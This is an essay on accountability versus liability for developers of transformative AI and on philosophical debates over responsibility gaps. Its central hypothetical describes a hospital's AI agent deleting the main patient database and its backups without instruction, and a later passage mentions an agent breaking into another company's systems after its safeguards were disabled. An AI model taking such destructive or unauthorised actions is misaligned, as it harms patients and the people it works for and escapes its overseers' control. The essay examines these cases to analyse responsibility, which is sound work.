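# Accountability and liability as ways of making developers responsible for transformative AI

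## What is the difference between accountability and liability?

Accountability and liability are two ways of making a company responsible for the artificial intelligence (AI) it builds. Under a liability rule, a person harmed by the AI can sue the company for compensation, or the state can punish it. Under an accountability rule, the company has to explain and justify its conduct to an outside body, such as a regulator, which can question the company and impose consequences. This obligation usually starts long before any harm occurs.

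Both ideas are much older than computers, but they matter more now because of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system could do more harm than any court could repair, and its developers cannot fully predict how it will behave. Governments have to decide how much to rely on payment after harm and how much on duties beforehand, and that choice is hard to discuss when people use "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably.

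### A hospital loses its records

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program in which an AI model carries out a long task by itself by opening files and running commands, to clear out duplicate patient files. The agent runs short of storage and deletes the main database to make room. It then deletes the backups, which it classed as duplicates. Surgeons cancel a day of operations, and a patient whose allergy appeared only in the lost records receives the wrong drug and nearly dies. Nobody told the agent to delete the database or the backups, and nobody at the company that trained the model had seen it do anything similar.

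A model's developer is the company that trains it, and a deployer is a company or person that uses it in a product or task. Here the deployer is the hospital.

Under an accountability regime, the developer would have had duties well before that night. A regulator could have required it to record what data it used in training, test what the model does when it has permission to delete files, warn hospitals about the limits it found, and name someone who could shut the agent down. The regulator could also have read the test results and refused to accept them. After the deletion, the developer would have had to report the incident, hand over its logs, answer questions and perhaps withdraw the model until it had found the fault, but none of these requirements would have compensated the patient.

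Under a liability regime, outsiders could do almost nothing before the deletion. While the records are intact, the hospital has no loss to sue over. The developer may test more carefully because its lawyers know it could be sued, but no outsider has a right to see the tests. After the deletion, the hospital and the patient can each sue. They have to show what they lost and why the developer should bear the cost rather than the hospital's own technical staff. If they win, they get paid. If the developer settles on condition that they keep quiet, the other hospitals that run the same agent may never learn what happened.

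The case is harder than one involving ordinary software because the agent is a learning system. Its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote, and it may keep changing in use. If someone had programmed a clean-up tool by hand, an investigator could find the line of code that determined which files to delete, and who wrote it. A trained system has no such line. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps in building one. One group picks a dataset and turns a loose aim into a task that a model can learn. Another group chooses the type of model and the procedure that will adjust it. Developers then run the training many times with different settings and keep the version that does best on a measure they chose. Chance also affects the result: the same model, trained on the same data in a different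 order, can behave differently, and for one tumour-detection model the differences in performance were surprisingly large. After release, a system that was accurate at first can drift into error without anyone changing it, because its dataset goes stale as the world changes (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*).

An investigator trying to learn why the agent deleted the backups may therefore find a dozen decisions that made the deletion more likely, but no instruction to delete them. Cooper and colleagues think that people can trace harms through such a chain of decisions if they do the technical work. Others see a responsibility gap, where a machine does harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it.

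### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Bovens recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and notes that authorities now account to citizens instead. He also complains that the word has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens studies public administration, and he was worried about the European Union, whose powers many people thought had outgrown the means of checking them. He needed a definition that an official could fail to meet, so that he could test whether officials were accountable.

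Bovens's definition of accountability has become a standard one in writing about algorithms. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a regulator, a court, an auditor or a legislature, and Bovens would also count a journalist.

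Transparency alone does not meet this definition. A developer that posts a safety document on its website has been transparent, but it has not given an account to anyone in particular, and no one can make it answer a follow-up question. Control is also a broader idea than accountability. A statute that forbids AI agents to delete medical backups controls the developer, but it creates accountability only if the developer must also show somebody that its agent complies. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish anyone but still get people redress.

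The definition also leaves a lot open. Cooper and colleagues read four parameters out of it that anyone designing an accountability regime has to fill in: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. (Bovens's own fourth question is why the actor feels bound to give an account at all.)

For the hospital, even deciding who is accountable is difficult. Bovens describes four strategies for a forum dealing with a large organisation. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for his or her own contribution. He considers the last the fairest. Courts and regulators often prefer the first, because they then don't have to work out which employee did what. Cooper and colleagues add that lawmakers may choose an accountable party that did not directly cause the harm, because it has the money to pay or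 can explain what happened.

"For what" could mean the lost records, or the risk that every hospital ran while the agent had permission to delete. The answer affects "to whom" the developer is accountable. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a model that makes more errors for one part of the population and harms one member of that group. The developer might owe an account to that person, or to the whole group it exposed to the risk. Forums such as a medical regulator, a court and a patients' association would want different information about the deletion and apply different tests, so they could reach different verdicts. Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many eyes. "Under which circumstances" covers whether the developer must report only after an accident or before every release, and how much it must disclose.

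In many arguments about accountability, both sides seem right because they disagree about whom it is owed to. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives the example of the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders have in mind what the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls agent accountability, in which someone who has delegated a task checks on the person who carries it out. Its critics have in mind forensic accountability, which concerns wrongdoing and the people who suffer from it. An AI developer could likewise report scrupulously to its investors and customers but owe the injured patient no explanation.

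People also use "accountable" to praise a company that welcomes scrutiny and admits its mistakes. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an institutional arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. The mechanism matters more for governing AI because it also works on companies that lack the virtue.

### The parts of a liability claim

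A claim for compensation has four parts: a harm, a ground of responsibility, causation and a remedy. A claimant must establish the first three to receive any compensation.

The harm has to be one that courts recognise. Bodily injury and property damage qualify almost everywhere. Cooper and colleagues observe that courts do not yet recognise many of the harms that people associate with learning systems, including some privacy violations, manipulation, and unfair discrimination by automated decisions. The patient with the allergy easily meets this requirement, but someone whom a chatbot has gradually manipulated may have no claim.

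The ground of responsibility is the reason for making this particular defendant pay. Most often it is fault, which includes both intending the harm and negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discusses both in "Computing and Accountability" (1994), reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007). Her example is Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program, the Internet Worm. A bug in his code caused widespread damage that he had not intended, but few people were willing to excuse him for that reason. Arguments about negligence often depend on foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm. Foreseeability is the weak point of the patient's case, since nobody at the developer had seen the model do anything similar.

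Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was, so the claimant does not need to prove fault. Milk producers pay for illness from spoiled milk, and a circus pays for injuries from an escaped tiger. Critics object that this makes people pay for harm that was not their fault. Nissenbaum reports the usual reply, that strict liability serves the public interest because it gives sellers of dangerous things a reason to take extraordinary care, places the cost on those best able to bear it and to guard against the harm, and saves everyone the expense of litigating fault.

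Causation links the defendant's conduct to the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, and Nissenbaum notes that people routinely blame someone whose action did damage only in combination with another person's. The hospital gave the agent permission to delete files, so the developer will argue that the hospital caused its own loss. A court would have to weigh the two contributions.

Someone who is liable usually has to pay damages, but can be fined or imprisoned if the law treats the conduct as an offence. A right to damages is worth only as much as the defendant can pay, and lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. The person who pays does not have to be the person to blame. For example, insurers pay for accidents that their clients cause, and parents pay for damage that their children do.

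### Nissenbaum's distinction and her four barriers

Nissenbaum begins her article with a teacher who wants to know who shot a spitball at her. A boy in the back row raises his hand. He may have been aiming at someone else, and his classmates may have encouraged him. Those facts could affect what should happen to him, but he has already done what accountability requires by raising his hand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarizes Nissenbaum's view that liability is about finding a person to blame and to compensate for damage after the event. Once that person is found, everyone else may escape blame, which gives people a motive to look for excuses. In her view, accountability applies to everyone involved, and one person answering for the harm does not excuse the others.

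This overstates the law, since courts can hold several defendants liable for a single injury, but it is right about when a lawsuit ends. A claimant can recover her loss only once, and the case is over when she has her money, even if nobody has discovered why the agent deleted the backups. The size of the payment also depends mainly on the size of the loss, so a developer can owe millions for a small mistake and nothing for reckless conduct that happens to hurt nobody.

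Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist whose essay on professional responsibility Weckert also reprints, tells a story that shows how little a company may consider when it thinks only about its legal position. A defence contractor had to build a shoulder-held missile launcher that would destroy a certain type of helicopter at 1,000 yards with 97% efficiency. The launcher exceeded that requirement, but a software error sometimes made it overheat and burn the person holding it to death. When the government withheld the final payment, the contractor sued, arguing that the system fully complied with the specification.

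Nissenbaum's main concern was that fewer and fewer people would accept accountability in a society full of computers. She named four barriers to accountability and returned to them in a 1996 essay. In 2022 she, Cooper and their co-authors revisited all four to see how they apply to machine learning.

The barrier of "many hands" arises because computer systems are the work of groups. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987, three of whom died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a bad interface, and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. The engineers who studied the accidents found it hard to blame a single person. Machine learning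 involves even more people, because companies now build on models that other companies have trained. Cooper and colleagues point out that a component supplied by one contributor may therefore itself be the work of many hands.

Programmers have long spoken of bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues write that calling an error a bug may have been a mere ploy in 1996, but that the excuse is more plausible for a learning system, because statistical models do make errors. They imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time. When it misses a tumour, the developer can reply that this was one of the expected errors. Yet somebody decided that 94% was accurate enough for use on patients, and that person is responsible for the decision. As debugging tools improve, errors that once seemed unavoidable start to look like sloppy work.

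The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose position Lechterman describes, argue that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. That seems a poor substitute for holding people accountable. Deleting the hospital's agent would not explain why it erased the backups, and the people who trained and installed it would not have to answer for the loss. Developers of learning systems can also use a subtler scapegoat by attributing a harmful result to the randomness of training.

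Nissenbaum called the last barrier "ownership without liability". Software companies assert their rights over a product and disclaim responsibility for what it does in the same licence. Cooper and colleagues report that companies now also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that makers of automated machines shift blame to users, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

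The problems of many hands and bugs probably get worse as AI systems grow larger, whatever anyone intends, but ownership without liability is a legal arrangement that a legislature could change. It also complicates Nissenbaum's distinction between accountability and liability, because here a lack of liability weakens accountability. She and her 2022 co-authors accept this, and recommend strict liability for a range of harms that many hands produce, on the ground that it would move the "bad luck" from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. They also don't regard the barriers as fixed. When researchers found that learning systems discriminated unfairly, many treated this as a problem for developers to solve, though they could have called it a bug or an inherent property of the mathematics.

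### The two frameworks side by side

| | Liability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A harm that courts recognise | A role or activity, such as training or selling a powerful model |
| Timing | The obligation to pay arises after the harm | The obligation to explain runs before and after any harm |
| Who enforces it | The victim, through a court; for offences, a prosecutor | A forum, such as a regulator, auditor, legislature or court |
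| What someone must show | The claimant shows harm, a ground of responsibility and causation | The developer shows that its conduct met the standard |
| Who benefits | Mainly the victim who sues | Everyone exposed to the system, including people who never learn of the risk |
| What follows | Damages or punishment | Questions and a judgement, then possibly a fine, an order to change or withdraw the system, or bad publicity |

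For learning systems, the most important difference may be in what someone must show. In a lawsuit, the patient has to establish how the model came to delete the backups, even though most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. Under an accountability regime, the developer has to explain what happened. However, the patient can sue without waiting for an official to take an interest in the case.

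### Does accountability come before harm and liability after it?

A common shorthand is that accountability comes before a harm and liability after it. This has some basis in legislation. Kretschmer and colleagues studied the European Union's draft plans for AI and found two kinds of rule: *ex ante* (in advance) obligations meant to make systems safe, and *ex post* (afterwards) liability to compensate people if a risk materialised. The advance obligations were a departure for digital technology. Since the 1990s, legislators had generally let providers build first and answer only for actual breaches of the law, and had kept strict advance controls for exceptional cases such as nuclear technology and human cloning.

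Scholars of accountability would find the shorthand odd, because most of them place accountability after the event. Bovens calls it retrospective in nature. According to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, it "basically takes place ex post", even when policymakers anticipate it. Official inquiries fit this description. For example, after a software error caused the Ariane 5 rocket to fail in 1996, an inquiry board investigated and published a report, which Kroll (2020) cites in *Accountability in Computer Systems*. The board's job was to explain the failure, and it had no role in compensation.

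The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one describes the timing of accountability relative to the conduct and the other relative to the harm. An account always concerns past conduct, but that conduct can come long before any harm. When an inspector reviews a developer's safety tests a week before release, the tests are already done, but any accident would still be in the future. In Bovens's political example, parliamentary commissions can require ministers to justify their positions before travelling to Brussels, and can make them adjust those positions if the justification is unconvincing.

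Liability also affects what companies do before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Writers with otherwise different aims agree on this. Nissenbaum argues for holding people answerable on the grounds that they then try hardest to avoid the harm. Kretschmer and colleagues would make liability the main instrument for regulating AI, partly because of what companies would have to do in anticipation. A developer that may have to remedy a breach needs to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it, so it has to keep records from the start. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the prospect of punishment can also encourage a company to find ways of shifting the blame. Neither argument includes measurements of how large these effects are.

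Liability is also hard to separate from accountability because it is partly a form of it. Bovens counts courts among the forums, and civil remedies and fines among the consequences that an actor may face. He also mentions the political scientist Jonathan Koppell, who lists liability as one of five dimensions of accountability, alongside transparency, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. If the patient sues for negligence and the case goes to trial, the developer has to explain how it tested the model and defend that testing under questioning. The court then passes judgement and may order the developer to pay damages. This process includes every element of Bovens's definition of accountability, with damages as the sanction.

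Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay if the patient showed that the agent deleted her records and that she came to harm as a result. The court would not need to ask how carefully the company had tested the model, and the company might decide that paying was cheaper than finding out what went wrong. An early settlement has much the same effect, because the company pays without having to justify its conduct in court. So liability is part of accountability when a court makes the defendant justify its conduct. Otherwise, it is closer to an insurance scheme. Cooper and colleagues seem right to call being liable "related but not identical" to being accountable.

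From here on, "liability" means a legal obligation to compensate for harm that has occurred, or to bear punishment for it. "Accountability" means a standing obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. An "advance duty" is an obligation that applies before any harm occurs, such as documentation, testing, oversight or incident reporting. It becomes part of accountability when the developer must answer to a forum for how it has carried out the duty. These meanings are narrower than Koppell's, and they separate liability from accountability even though a negligence trial involves both. The distinction is useful because a legislature can give victims a right to damages without requiring developers to report anything, or require reports without giving victims a right to sue. Using one word for both would make it harder to ask which of those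 laws prevents more harm.

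## Can anyone be responsible for behaviour that nobody predicted?

A law that makes a developer pay or explain itself is easier to defend if the developer really is responsible for what its system did. The developer of the hospital's agent could deny responsibility, since it never told the agent to delete the backups and had never seen the model do anything like that. Philosophers have argued about this defence since 2004, when Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap*.

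### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where responsibility is easy to place. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and takes responsibility for them. If the machine does something that is not in the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. A man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the fault lies with whoever made it. With a learning machine, nobody can write the manual. The argument then runs as follows:

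1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it.
2. She had control only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. For a machine, this includes being able to predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. They therefore lack control over what it does.
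5. So it is unfair to hold any of them responsible for it.

*Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of AI agents in software development, restates the argument and adds that the machine cannot bear the responsibility either, which leaves nobody who can.

Most of Matthias's article is a defence of step 3. An expert system, an older kind of AI, stores its knowledge as explicit rules that a person can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large grid of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers have to test it and watch what happens. A system that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, often while in use, so its test results also go out of date. Such a system improves partly by making errors, and its maker cannot remove them without stopping the learning.

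He gives four examples. A learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so she misses an important meeting. A Mars rover that has learned to judge terrain from its own experience drives into a hole. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist tells healthy people they are ill. A robot dog finds that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. In each case, the manufacturer can say that the design was sound and that nobody could have foreseen this particular result.

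Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic because simpler machines cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. So he accepts the gap and asks for changes in moral practice and legislation to deal with it, but does not say what those changes should be.

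### What exactly did nobody predict?

"Unpredictable" can mean at least four things here, and a developer may be ignorant of one and well informed about another.

| What is unpredictable | In the hospital | What the developer could know before release |
|---|---|---|
| The exact output | That the agent would delete these backups on this night | Almost nothing |
| The kind of harm | That an agent with permission to delete files might delete ones that people need | Often a good deal, because the task and the permissions suggest it |
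| How often it happens | Whether this goes wrong once in a hundred runs or once in a million | An estimate, if it tests under realistic conditions |
| How the system changes after release | Whether months of use will alter what the agent treats as a duplicate | Little, unless someone keeps watching |

If control means predicting exact outputs, step 3 is clearly true, but steps 1 and 2 are not believable. A driver who speeds past a school can't predict which child she will hit, or whether she will hit one at all, but nobody excuses her for that reason. She can fairly be blamed because she could foresee the kind of harm and knew that speeding made it more likely. The legal test of foreseeability usually works in a similar way. So the argument succeeds only if the makers can't foresee the kind of harm, and Matthias's own examples don't show that. Makers can foresee that a lift might keep people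 waiting or that a rover might fall into a hole. The robot dog's galloping may be a surprise, but a collision with a child is an obvious risk of letting a robot run around a family's flat.

Matthias considers frequency in a footnote, using the example that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He replies that this does not help to settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. This standard is too strict, since people hold a drug's maker responsible for the rate of harm that it accepted, even though nobody can guarantee that the drug will never harm a patient. Cooper and colleagues made the same point about the skin-cancer detector that is right 94% of the time.

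The lung-cancer program is an awkward example for Matthias. Its makers knew it would make mistakes and designed it so that most would be false alarms rather than missed tumours. He says it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for the false alarms, and he may be right. But if so, it is because the programmer made a defensible choice about errors, which only someone with considerable control could make.

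Matthias's argument is stronger for systems that change after release. A lift company could test its system thoroughly in March and know little about how the same lifts behave in December, including what sort of mistakes they make. Even here, his argument depends on agents acting beyond their creator's view. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can often monitor it and switch it off.

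His argument therefore applies only to kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect and to systems that have changed since anyone last checked them, rather than to learning machines in general. Neither is necessarily rare with transformative AI, since a system with new capabilities may also cause new kinds of harm.

### Four gaps instead of one

"Responsibility" is as ambiguous as "unpredictable". In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps and argue that Matthias described only one.

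A **culpability gap** arises when people cause harm but each of them has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a crash involving a partly automated car. The driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers, the drivers whose data improved the system, a standards agency and a licensing body all played a part, and perhaps none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash. Large bureaucracies and corporations had this "problem of many hands" long before learning systems made it worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, and that victims with nobody to blame may look for a scapegoat.

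A **moral accountability gap** arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell her patient why she reached a diagnosis, even though the patient is asking an ordinary question and not accusing her of anything.

The **public accountability gap** concerns officials, who owe explanations to a forum in Bovens's sense. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from case workers to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain why the welfare systems they built for some American states had failed.

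An **active responsibility gap** exists when people who build or use AI don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. A manager may sincerely believe that her product benefits the public and that its side effects are someone else's concern. Soldiers may know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully, but have too little training to do so or give in to pressure from their superiors.

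Duties imposed in advance could help most with active responsibility and public accountability. A regulator can require a developer to name the person who tests the agent, train her, and give her the power to stop a release. It can also require suppliers to give a public hospital the records it needs to explain its decisions. These duties would help less with moral accountability. Documentation can show why the developer trusted the model, but perhaps nobody can explain why the model classed the backups as duplicates. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't expect technical tools for explaining AI to solve this problem on their own, because an explanation that specialists work out long after an event may not have helped anyone prevent it.

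Advance duties can narrow the culpability gap only indirectly, by taking away excuses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour "meaningful human control", which requires, among other things, that for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do and accepts that others may legitimately hold her to account for what it does. If she then releases or uses it recklessly, she can't plead ignorance. But there is a danger of choosing the wrong person. *Where Accountability Lives* cites Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. At the hospital, this would probably be the technician who started the agent.

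### Responsibility for the decision to release

The most direct reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to put the unpredictable machine into use. He anticipated this reply, and accepts in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but several of his critics consider it the main one.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, treats using such a system as a form of delegation. In one of her cases, a good care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adjust to each person's preferences. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. Although nobody foresaw this, Porter attributes the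 injury to the people who delegated the task, both those who chose to use the robot in the home and those who designed and approved it for that purpose. She treats blame as a separate question, and holds that they are to blame if they were negligent or if their purpose did not justify exposing residents to the risk.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, call this kind of blame indirect and say it can fall on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare it to blaming a drunk person for an accident. He may have no control over what he does while drunk, but he could have prevented the accident while he was still sober.

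A defender of the gap can reply that if a company was wrong to release a dangerous system, it was wrong even if no harm followed. Its fault therefore lies in taking the risk, and someone still has to show that it is to blame for the injury. Some releases are also justified. Matthias points out that there may be no safer system to choose, and the lung-cancer program serves places that would otherwise have no expert diagnosis. If its makers tested it properly, warned its users and had good reason to go ahead, then nobody is to blame on Porter's account either when a healthy patient gets the wrong result. She can still attribute the error to the makers, but this is a weaker kind of responsibility than victims usually want.

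The reply counts against careless releases but not careful ones, which seems fair. It also makes the developer's defence harder to use as the hospital's supplier would like, because a company that knows its system behaves in surprising ways cannot excuse itself just by saying it was surprised. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point about a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about individual engineers, who have less power over such decisions.

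### Answering without being at fault

Other philosophers separate responsibility from fault. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), borrows an example from Bernard Williams about a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the child's parents an account of what happened, even if all he can say is that he did his best and couldn't stop in time.

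Under what Kiener calls "strict moral answerability", a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. She need not have been careless. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver has a duty to avoid hitting people, and after an accident that duty becomes a duty to do the next best thing.

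Applied to AI, this makes too many people responsible. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when fog seems to clear. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, and so do any testers, safety consultants and regulators who contributed. Questioning all of them is impractical, and it would be unjust to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that someone volunteer. He and David Enoch have argued that a person can take on responsibility by declaring that she does, and others may then hold her answerable without choosing her arbitrarily. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which surveys the debate, also mentions Goetze's proposal that people can bear vicarious responsibility for AI through "moral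 entanglement".

This account still leaves out blame, which is what Matthias's followers thought AI had removed. Kiener replies that there is a responsibility gap only where responsibility is needed as well as missing. Nobody sees a gap in the movements of the planets, for example, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. If people have to answer for the harm they cause, he sees no clear need to blame them as well, unless their answers reveal a fault. Some philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the lorry driver is even answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement.

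Kiener may be right about that, but his theory has two weaknesses when applied to AI developers. It covers only kinds of harm that someone had an obligation to guard against, so it might not cover a wholly new kind. He also sets a low bar for what counts as an answer. The child's parents may learn almost everything there is to know from "I did my best", but they would learn very little if a company with months of test results and logs said the same. A forum would need to see those records to judge whether the statement was true.

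### Is there a gap at all?

Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think the responsibility gap exists but is neither new nor a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. People accept that nobody is culpable, as long as engineers have kept the risk as low as technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it. They could accept the same about AI.

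Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts broadly know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but that reasonable precautions for learning systems are still in dispute, so the comparison assumes what it needs to prove. They also object to letting engineers settle the standard among themselves. Courts used to judge medical negligence by what the profession considered acceptable, but have been moving away from this because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative.

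Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there are any responsibility gaps, which they define as cases where an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that either the harm was an accident and blame is not fitting, or somebody is indirectly to blame. This argument doesn't help a victim who cannot find out which of the two happened. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two others, one about knowledge ("epistemic responsibility gaps") and one about control ("control misalignments"). According to *Responsibility gaps and technology*, much of the dispute repeats an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to attitudes such as resentment. That would explain why people who agree about the facts of a case still disagree about whether there is a responsibility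 gap.

These arguments may also leave some gaps. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* points out that statements, promises and orders create commitments towards a particular listener. If a clinic's chatbot promises a patient an appointment on Friday, somebody should owe her that appointment. The paper argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy for someone else does not solve the problem. Deciding that nobody is to blame for the broken promise doesn't solve it either, since the patient's complaint is that nobody made her a promise.

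Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replace the responsibility gap with a "control gap", which may be the most useful part of their work. A control gap is the difference between the causal control that an artificial agent exercises and the moral control that it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The hospital's agent could delete the backups, but it did not take the patients into account. Such a gap exposes people to unacceptable risk even if nobody has been hurt yet, so there is a duty to close it. They suggest doing so through safety engineering, meaningful human control, social control, or giving machines moral agency of their own. On this view, a developer's inability to predict its system is a reason to restrict the system before release, whereas Matthias treats it as an excuse afterwards.

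### Tracing responsibility to intentions

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS, 2026), Hilbert tries to close the gap in responsibility for unpredicted behaviour by looking at how machine learning works. Training cannot begin until somebody chooses an objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. This is true even of language models, whose makers chose to train them to predict the next piece of text.

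Hilbert describes five layers of human intention. Someone sets the objective. The developer selects the data and trains the model. A deployer decides who will use it and with what safeguards, and a user tells it what to do. Finally, the people who operate and use it have a duty to watch for harm and correct it. One of his examples is an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its designers chose past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Although they did not intend it, this choice led the algorithm to favour White patients over sicker Black ones.

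Hilbert argues that responsibility depends on how specific a person's intention was and how foreseeable the result was. He compares a language model to a die. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not the roll. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the maker is responsible for having designed a die that can do this and for warning people about it. The chance is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or about 0.08%. (Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is roughly the chance for one particular number.) A language model is like a die with astronomically many sides, and its developer is responsible for the odds. This includes responsibility for harmful outputs the developer didn't intend, if its choices made that category of output a foreseeable risk.

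This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a trained system's behaviour has no identifiable source, and it gives investigators a list of people to question. Hilbert also gives persuasive evidence that developers can change how likely a behaviour is. He reports that safety scores for emotional grooming and manipulation range from 0% to 90% across models, which would be strange if such behaviour were beyond anyone's control.

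But the argument depends less on intention than the title suggests. Every manufactured object results from intentional choices, including the lorry that killed the child. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to one's end. That is true of a person who chooses the means, but neither the hospital nor the developer chose to delete the backups. The hospital wanted more storage space and the agent found a way to get it, which is what people use learning systems for. To hold the developer responsible, Hilbert has to claim that this category of harm was foreseeable. If it was, Matthias's argument fails without any theory of intention. Otherwise, the chain of intentions shows only that the developer was one of the causes.

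The comparison with a die has a similar problem, because a die's maker can calculate the chance of any sequence of rolls, but an AI developer can't do the same for a model's behaviour. Hilbert himself estimates that a single full-length prompt to GPT-4 could take about 10⁶⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different forms, so nobody can certify how a model will behave on all of them. Testing can show a developer roughly how often common failures occur, but it reveals much less about the rarest ones, which could matter most for transformative AI.

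Hilbert says that the chain of responsibility holds even for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed. When a system finds an unexpected way to pursue a goal that somebody gave it, he thinks this deepens that person's responsibility. His example is an agent that broke into another company's systems after its operator had disabled its safety controls and told it only to score well on a security test. That case is easy because the operator removed the safeguards. Goal misgeneralisation, which he mentions only in passing, is harder. A system learns a goal that matches the objective during training but departs from it in new situations, so it ends up pursuing something nobody asked for.

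According to Hilbert, a system would break the chain only if it replaced its own objectives with goals that owed nothing to human input, and he says no such system exists. In every other case, the chain is just weaker or stronger. But he also thinks that responsibility weakens with the chain. If responsibility were spread over hundreds of people at several companies, it could become so weak that it would be unfair to blame any of them more than slightly, and victims would find this hard to distinguish from the culpability gap.

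### If nobody is to blame

Suppose some of the gap is real, and the developer of the hospital's agent tested it well, gave proper warnings and had no reason to expect what happened. Blaming the company would then be unfair. Matthias thinks making it liable would be unfair too, but he reaches this conclusion by treating moral and legal responsibility together, and it doesn't follow from the unfairness of blame. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong, and someone has to bear the loss in any case.

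Before Matthias introduces the learning rover in his article, he describes one that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost collectively, through means such as taxation and insurance. A legislature could decide that the developer should pay instead of the taxpayer, even when no one is at fault.

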